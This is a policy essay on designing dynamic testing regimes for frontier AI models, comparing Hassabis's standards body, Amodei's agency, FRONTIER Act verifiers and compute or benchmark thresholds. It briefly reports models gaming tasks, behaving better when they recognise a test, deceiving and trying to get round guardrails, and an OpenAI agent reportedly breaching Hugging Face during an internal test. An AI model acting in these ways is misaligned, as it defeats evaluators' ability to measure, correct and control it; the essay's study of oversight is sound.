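# Dynamic testing of frontier AI models: designing a regime that rewards responsible developers without slowing innovation

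## What dynamic testing of frontier models means

Dynamic testing means testing the most capable AI models under rules that change on a schedule or when evidence calls for it. The rules that can change are the tests themselves, which models must take them, or the standard a model must reach. A fixed benchmark, by contrast, uses the same published questions and scoring year after year. Governments and AI companies want such testing because the newest models may help people break into computer networks or work on biological weapons, and nobody can tell from a model's code how good it is at either. The idea became widely known on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a US body that would test the strongest models before release and renew its tests about every three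 months.

Fixed benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. In April 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE, a set of nine tasks that measure how well software handles English sentences, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable. Systems at the time did poorly on it. By July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people who took the test, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher on the same questions. Much the same team had already published a harder replacement, SuperGLUE.

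This was an inconvenience for language researchers, who wrote a new test, but it would be more serious for a safety regime. Suppose officials clear new models by comparing their scores with those of older, harmless ones. Once every model scores near the top, officials can still compare the scores but can no longer tell from them which model is dangerous.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can therefore leave the category without being altered, because better ones appear. Official definitions tend to be relative in the same way. The Australian government, which announced plans for compulsory protections on 10 November 2026, describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI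 Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement gave no threshold. A working regime needs one, and each regime sets it differently.

Testers do three rather different jobs on such models. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. The industry association behind Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common designs, which are easiest to see with biological weapons:

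- In a relative assessment, testers compare benchmark scores. If a new model scores consistently lower in biology than a model that earlier testing cleared, they infer that the new one is acceptable too.
- In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as practical laboratory work, and testers check whether the model can supply it to a novice.
- In a threat simulation, novices work through a harmless imitation of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

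Benchmarks are quick to run but often give a shallow picture. Studies with human participants take far longer, but the Forum regards them as better evidence about the real world.

A behaviour test checks what a model tends to do unprompted, such as lying or going beyond its instructions. A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model stop dangerous use. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report, describes how a safeguard test usually comes about. If a model turns out to be very capable at hacking, its developer may train it to refuse hacking requests from the public, and someone then has to test whether the refusals hold.

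Testers can easily confuse questions about capability with questions about behaviour, and their results suffer when they do. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets a low mark on a capability test, though it may know the answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore tells testers to separate refusals from real limits of ability. Testers should push a model as hard as they like when testing whether it can deceive its operators, but pushing spoils a test of whether it deceives them unprompted.

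Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Even the phrasing of a request can change a model's score, so the Forum suggests putting the same request in several forms, such as "How would you make this compound?" and "What is the procedure for making this compound?"

GLUE became saturated, meaning that the best models scored so high that it could no longer distinguish between them. Distinguishing between models matters much more than the absolute score. A saturated test of a dangerous skill still has some use, because a top score means testers cannot rule the skill out. But testers can no longer use it for reassurance or to tell whether the next model is more dangerous than the last.

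Contamination is a different fault, in which a model's training data contains test questions or answers. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, which can easily include a published test and its answers. A high score may then reflect memory, even if nobody intended to cheat. The standard remedy is a held-out test, which testers keep secret from developers so that nobody can train a model on it.

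New questions each quarter deal with saturation and, for a while, with contamination, but they don't fix other weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told KPBS that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry about test awareness, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Mallen doesn't conclude that testing is pointless, and he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they game a task, are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

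### Four things that can change

People who call a testing regime "dynamic" may mean any of four changes, and a regime can make one without the others.

The questions are the most obvious part of a test to change. When a set has saturated or leaked, testers retire it and write another. They then have to remember that a model that scores 90 on the old set and 40 on the new one has not become any safer.

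The range of models covered can also change. For example, a regime might cover every model scoring above 80 on some benchmark. If the regulator keeps this threshold, ordinary models will eventually cross it, including those of small companies with no special risks to manage. Raising the threshold would exempt models that seemed dangerous enough to test last year, even though they are just as dangerous as before.

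The standard itself, meaning what a model or its developer has to achieve, can also change. Under the Australian plan, companies would have to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change", according to Piper Alderman. For a developer, this is probably the most costly of the four kinds of change, because a product that met the rules in spring can break them in autumn without having changed. A testing body can also change the standard by accident, if it brings in harder questions and keeps the old pass mark.

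Last, a regime can test a model once before release, again afterwards, or throughout its life. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed a framework on 7 October 2026 that combines continuous testing by government and independent experts with audits before release. Early tests matter more when a release cannot be reversed, and the Frontier Model Forum lists reversibility among its considerations for timing. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose files thousands of people have downloaded, so for open models a bad result after release comes too late to prevent much harm.

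### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a Standards Body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In the interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. Industry would provide most of the funds. He expects high costs because the body must attract first-rate staff and run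 tests that need a great deal of computing power.

The Standards Body first chooses benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that meets the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether it is closed or published, and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds, for example from start-ups or universities, stay exempt. The body would keep revising the benchmarks as capabilities grow.

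Frontier Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government's large research centres, to test the models in areas that bear on national security, especially cybersecurity and biological threats. Models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, would also be tested for signs of deception and for attempts to get round their guardrails. Hassabis also wants assessors to check whether AI-generated images carry digital watermarks and whether models write out their reasoning in words people can read. If a critical vulnerability is found after release, the lab would work with the body to deal with it.

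In the terms above, the cyber and biological evaluations are capability tests, and the search for deception is a behaviour test. Hassabis says little about safeguard tests. The guardrail tests cover a model's own attempts to escape its limits, and he does not mention testing whether a malicious user could persuade the model to ignore them, though he is very unlikely to object to such tests.

The body would update the tests often, "perhaps quarterly to start", replacing outdated or saturated benchmarks with new ones. At first it would develop the new tests in consultation with the labs. Later it should be able to write its own held-out tests to prevent overfitting (tuning a model to a known test until its score rises more than its ability). A wider market of third-party auditors would help with both the assessments and the new tests.

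Under the plan, the assessment could become compulsory once it has proved effective and robust. A developer could then deploy a Frontier Model in the US market only if the model passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the dangers became serious enough. Hassabis hopes other countries will eventually build on this American start and agree on shared standards. He told Axios that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026.

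So the plan is dynamic in some of the four ways but not others. It provides for regular revision of the questions and the coverage thresholds. But it mostly limits testing to one point, shortly before release, and it contains almost nothing about the standard a model must meet.

The essay still set off talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body, according to people who spoke to CNN for Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. By the end of that month, the three companies reportedly planned a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" modeled on FINRA, having first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.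 The White House already has its own voluntary review, also up to 30 days before release, but when Scripps News ran its report in September, officials had not published which models qualify or how the review works.

The firmest dates so far come from a separate, voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Having each company hire its own auditor falls short of having a common examiner run the same tests on all of them.

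### The two claims

Hassabis says in a single sentence that his plan would be technically focused, support innovation and give developers a reason to behave responsibly. The plan could support innovation without encouraging responsibility, or the reverse, and he says very little about how it would do either.

To protect innovation, the essay proposes exempting everything below the frontier. The better argument that testing need not slow innovation comes from Hassabis's interview with Axios. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules to go by. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to restrict its GPT-5.6 model at launch to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call." If the realistic alternative to a testing body is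 this sort of improvisation, a known procedure could well save developers time.

How much time testing adds depends on details Hassabis leaves open. "Up to 30 days" limits how early a lab hands over its model, but it sets no minimum and gives the testing body no deadline for finishing. He also doesn't address appeals, or what happens when a lab prepares for one quarter's tests but faces the next quarter's. A coordinated slowdown is meant to delay development, but he reserves it for emergencies.

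The means for encouraging responsibility are even weaker. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards (documents with a model's technical details), keep their internal cybersecurity strong, vet key personnel and spend enough on safety research. The reward Hassabis offers is prestige, which he described to Axios as "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". But a lab earns the Frontier label by building a model that scores high enough on the benchmarks, so a careless lab with a strong model gets the same label as a careful one. Prestige could still do some good if the body could withdraw the label for bad conduct, but Hassabis doesn't propose that.

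A ban on deployment would be a real penalty, but Hassabis doesn't define what counts as passing. On a test of weapons-related biology a high score is the bad outcome, so passing can't just mean doing well. It might mean scoring below some limit, which would reward developers for keeping their models ignorant of the subject or making them look ignorant. Or it might mean that a high-scoring model has safeguards strong enough to match, which would reward developers for building better safeguards. The second rule seems much closer to what Hassabis wants, but nothing in his essay commits the body to it. Most of what matters is in details like this, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after the essay, likewise argues that design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator works.

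Hassabis also has an interest in the answer, because he signed the essay as co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, a laboratory that the body would regulate. Since August 2026 he has been chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to his post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) lists both titles in October and adds that he leads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind from day to day, as senior vice president rather than chief executive, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, calls Kavukcuoglu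 the head of the laboratory in November.

This invites suspicion, and in a post quoted by The Straits Times, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. It seems too quick to conclude that Google wants to slow its rivals because its flagship model was late that summer, even though a company that is behind would gain the most from a power to slow everyone down. The plan would also bind Google's own releases, and Dario Amodei had called for a stricter regulator with the power to block unsafe models, even though he heads Anthropic, one of the companies that investors feared Google was falling behind. The suspicion applies more strongly to the plan's opening phase, when the laboratories would help write the tests for their own models and the body would not yet have held-out tests to check the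 results against.

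## Choosing who runs the tests and what powers they have

In a testing regime, one body can write and revise the tests, another can run them, and a third can have the power to keep a model off the market. Hassabis would eventually give nearly all of these roles to a single industry-funded body. Other proposals give them to a federal agency or to government-licensed private firms. By mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They disagree mainly about who should make the final decision.

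### Why legislators delegate the tests

If Congress wrote the tests into law, naming a benchmark and the highest score a model may get on it, only another law could change the benchmark. That bill would have to get through committees, both chambers and the president's office. The best model overtook people on the GLUE benchmark about fifteen months after its release, while a Congress sits for two years and most bills introduced in one never pass.

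Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks outdated numbers are only part of the problem. If customers end up doing much of the work of adapting a model, the danger may come mainly from how they set it up, and a law about models would regulate the wrong thing.

The usual answer is for the law to state a goal and delegate the technical rules to a named body. How quickly that body can act depends on the kind of rule. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before it issues a formal regulation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would give officials 180 days to write the first regulations, and any later change to the coverage thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Hassabis's proposed body would replace its tests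 about twice in that time. If tests are to change every quarter, somebody has to be able to change them without a formal regulation.

Letting specialists write the tests reduces accountability. Voters cannot remove them, and outsiders cannot inspect held-out questions. Some decisions that look technical are also political. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. No test can determine how much faster drug discovery would have to be to justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of fifty deaths. There is a good case for letting specialists choose the questions, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much risk the public should bear.

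### An industry body under federal supervision

Hassabis's body would write the tests, but it could not stop a release until the assessment became compulsory.

FINRA, his model, has more power and less freedom than the word "self-regulatory" suggests. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. But FINRA must file rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which invites public comments and has to approve many of the changes before they take effect. An AI body that had to do this for every new set of questions would lose most of the speed that makes the design attractive. A sensible compromise would let the body replace questions on its own but require federal approval for changes to the pass mark or the coverage thresholds.

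Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk had publicly praised the proposal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Agreement among competitors would make the body easier to set up, but it is poor evidence that the body would be strict, because most of those praising it run companies that would have to obey it.

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. The largest laboratories have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification. Start-ups and open-source developers mostly don't, and rules that their larger competitors helped write probably won't make much allowance for that. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan. His objection applies more to the version the companies later planned,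 which had no federal overseer, than to Hassabis's, which did.

### A federal agency that can block a release

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It calls for a federal agency with the power, from its first day of operation, to block a model's release. Axios compares the agency with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them.

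The main advantage of a government agency is that a bad result has immediate consequences, whereas under a voluntary scheme a laboratory can release the model anyway. An agency also answers to elected officials, since the president usually appoints its head and Congress sets its budget.

That connection to politics also has a disadvantage, because a permanent blocking power would make it easier to repeat episodes like the June freeze of Anthropic's models, unless the law also set out what the agency must prove and how a company could appeal. The Trump administration has resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines before sale) because it fears falling behind China. But Axios reports that officials privately concede that leaving the companies entirely alone will not work.

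An agency would still have to delegate some of the work. The FAA authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to do much of its certification work, partly because they know the aircraft better than its own staff do. Many people partly blamed this arrangement for the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would face the same shortage of experts, and most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them.

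Altman's own proposal is a US-led international forum, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and its members would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage over those who did not comply. It would deal with foreign developers better than a purely American regulator could. But several governments would probably have to agree on any important change, so the forum would be a poor place to write tests that need replacing every few months.

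### Private verifiers with a government licence

In April 2023 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As King describes it, the government sets the objectives and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way of meeting them. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, later proposed a version in which developers would join voluntarily and gain some protection from lawsuits. Fathom, a nonprofit that says it accepts no donations from corporations, promotes the same general idea under the name "independent verification organisations".

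*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by an author from Fathom, argues for independent verification. Existing state laws make developers publish their safety plans, which the article says leaves companies "grading their own homework". It compares independent verification to a car crash test.

If each verifier chooses its own methods, though, two companies may take quite different tests. The Dynamic Governance Model of Paulo Carvão and co-authors at Harvard avoids this by having a public-private partnership set evaluation standards and a market of private auditors check companies against them.

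The most detailed American plan for licensed verifiers is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts). The July text applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it.

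Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether the framework is good enough, which is much harder than checking whether the company follows it. The process would run as follows:

1. A firm applies for a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application describes the benchmarks and methods it intends to use and how it will keep them up to date.
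2. The Under Secretary grants the licence after finding that the plan is adequate and that the firm is independent of the AI industry.
3. A developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
4. The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether that is enough.
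5. If new information or an unexpected capability overturns an earlier finding, the verifier files an extra report within seven days of concluding so.

The verifiers would therefore choose the tests and could revise them without waiting for Congress. The bill sets no timetable for new tests, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if changes in technology had made its methods obsolete. This could work well, but revocation is a drastic penalty for using an old benchmark, and officials may hesitate to impose it when there are only two or three verifiers. The bill does at least provide for an annual report to Congress on how many verifiers there are and how independent they remain.

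The bill is less clear about how much testing the verifiers would do. It defines an assessment as a review of a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and precautions. A verifier could do much of that by reading documents and interviewing staff. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments would determine whether the work resembled Fathom's crash test or an ordinary company audit.

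A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The verifier could not stop a release itself. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

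The bill is weakest when a developer's precautions are poor but catastrophe is not imminent. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing its verifier access or failing to file a report, but the bill sets no fine for a bad assessment alone. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules would largely determine whether the six-monthly reports had any force.

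The bill also shows how delegation can weaken accountability. A verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The government's copies of the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, though the developer would have to publish a redacted version. King expects competition to keep standards up, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But because a developer may well want a lenient one, standards would have to depend mainly on the threat of losing the licence, along with rules on conflicts of interest.

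King supports the bill but would change which companies it covers. A company could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the verifier because it had little revenue, so he would cover any company that meets either the spending or the revenue condition. The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing. The ban on lowering the threshold seems the more serious fault, because it removes the flexibility that King considers the bill's greatest virtue.

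The choice of official has also drawn criticism. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the June draft would have had CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, license the verifiers. The July bill gave the job to a new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes that office. CAISI has testers but lacks the legal authority to regulate, which the Under Secretary would have. However, the new office would start without an established staff and would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations.

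Even so, most of the specialists who commented preferred the bill to the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", called the bill the best AI safety bill yet introduced, according to King. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's auditing provisions but asked for improvements in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less enthusiastic, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

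### The designs compared

The table sets these designs beside the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to found.

| Design | Who writes the tests | Who can change them, and how fast | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first with the laboratories | The body, about every three months | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |
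| Amodei's federal agency | The agency sets the standards | The agency; formal regulations would take months | The agency, from the start |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Each verifier, in a plan the government approves | Each verifier, with no fixed timetable | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Planned Standards Authority | The authority sets standards; outside organisations run tests | Not announced | Not announced |

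These designs can be combined, despite the rivalry between their supporters. An agency with the blocking power Amodei proposes could rely on tests from the body Hassabis proposes, or from licensed verifiers required to include a common set of questions. The organisation that writes the questions needs technical staff and the freedom to act quickly, while the one that blocks releases needs legal authority and must be open to challenge in court. Few organisations are good at both, so it seems better to divide the jobs. The organisations would need deadlines, however, or a release could be delayed for months while they argued over what a result meant.

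### What exists in December 2026

None of these designs is operating in the United States, though the industry body may be the closest. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan repeated the report on 28 September but had not verified it independently. By early December, there was no confirmed report that the companies had founded it.

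According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the planned authority would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also spell out what the laboratories' existing voluntary promises mean in practice. The planners had not agreed on whether it should run tests itself. Some wanted it to, because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

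Li reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an executive order for the federal partnership the companies first wanted, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before it would get involved. Li adds that the planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards might later apply to them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that this would shut out competitors while the three founders wrote the rules.

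Without government backing, such a body could expel a member but could not keep that member's models off the market. It could also breach competition law, since three rivals would be agreeing on conditions for releasing products. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An exemption would probably be easier to defend if the body were under federal supervision, as FINRA is.

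The White House Accord, which the six technology companies signed on 29 September, may produce useful audits, but it gives officials no new legal power to stop a release.

The FRONTIER Act is not law either. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported that it had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November.

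The dispute over the bill is now mainly about the states. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) already have laws that make frontier developers publish safety plans. The July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary names all three laws as the kind it is aimed at. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the bill's federal duties, the limits on states could survive, because the text does not make them depend on those duties. Developers would then have neither federal nor state duties in these areas.

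On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which the federal rules would override only state laws that protect the public less well, but no new bill text had followed a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would reportedly also require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

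Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The article describes $100 million a year for CAISI, a provision of the June draft, so it is uncertain which version he meant. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but they would still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

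The FRONTIER Act competes with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Their bill would require developers of the most expensive systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might miss a case like the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI agent. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would cover development and internal use, a considerable advantage if models can do damage before release.

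State legislators have proposed other approaches. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter of 12 February. Two California bills from 2025 were closer to the licensing model. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

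The European Commission already has stronger powers than any of the planned American bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike with Amodei's agency, developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release.

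The AI Act also deals with the slowness of legislation by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", without naming a benchmark. The required tests can therefore change without amending the law. But a developer may not know for certain whether its tests were good enough until the Commission, or eventually a court, has decided.

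## Deciding which models have to be tested

If the testing body sets the threshold for mandatory testing too low, it spends its time on harmless models and burdens their developers. A threshold that is too high, or that measures the wrong thing, can let a dangerous model reach the public without anyone examining it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises policymakers to start from a rule's purpose when deciding what should trigger it. A rule meant to spare start-ups might use a developer's revenue, while one meant to prevent cyberattacks might use a model's results on hacking tests. The report then considers when each measure can be known, how hard it is to determine and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because an earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and few complied.

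### Training compute

Most existing rules identify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm it.

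Compute was a reasonable proxy for ability while developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and gives better answers when it has more time to think, with no further training. Other developers soon copied the approach. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a California bill with a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the governor vetoed the month o1 was released.

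Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show that training compute and ability are now only loosely related. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, yet GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch's index of general ability. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative, but if they are right, a 10²⁶ threshold covers Grok 4 and misses the more capable GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, scores within a third of a point of GPT-5, but its compute, for which Epoch has a firmer estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, falls just below even the EU's threshold.

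Counting the computing used in training is also getting harder. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, and a regulator has to decide whether the computing behind that text counts. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, some work happens twice, and the regulator has to decide whether to count it twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its everyday use might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that each of these questions has several defensible answers, and that a company near the threshold will prefer whichever one puts it below.

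A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies cross it, and as methods improve, powerful models fall below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary companies but miss even more of the powerful models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should at most serve as a quick first filter. The EU gets around the problem by letting its regulator also consider benchmark results or the number of business users, and by letting a scientific panel alert the regulator to risky models that the threshold missed.

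### Benchmark scores

Hassabis prefers to set thresholds on benchmarks. Benchmark scores are closer to what a regulator cares about, and a threshold based on them would cover DeepSeek's model however cheaply the company trained it. Anyone with the test can check the score once a model is public. But a score only exists after training, which is too late for any rule about how to train the model.

The White House's voluntary review also relies on benchmarks. Under the executive order of June 2026, government benchmarking sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can ask officials about a model it is still building, which should help it plan. But outsiders can't check the director's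 decisions against a threshold that nobody has published.

General benchmarks miss narrow dangers. A model trained on specialised biological data might be hazardous in that field yet mediocre at everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, and covering any model that meets at least one of them. This seems right only if the screening is quick, because finding out whether a model meets a threshold itself requires some testing.

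A threshold on a single benchmark also stops working once the best models all score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks. For each one, Epoch AI fits a curve relating a model's general ability to its expected score. Because the benchmarks range from easy to hard, the index can distinguish among both weak and strong models, which lets it place models from different years on one scale.

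### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A regulator could instead decide by how far a model is behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum uses this deliberately broad definition to decide who can join. The Forum did not intend it as a legal threshold, but the definition is precise enough to try as one.

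A model has to score above the threshold to count as frontier. The table applies this rule to Epoch AI's published index values and treats a model's release date as the start of wide deployment.

| Threshold applies from | Model that has turned one year old | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| 12 September 2025 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| 17 December 2025 | o1 | 142.7 |
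| 31 March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
| 16 April 2026 | o3 | 147.1 |
| 10 June 2026 | o3-pro | 147.5 |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
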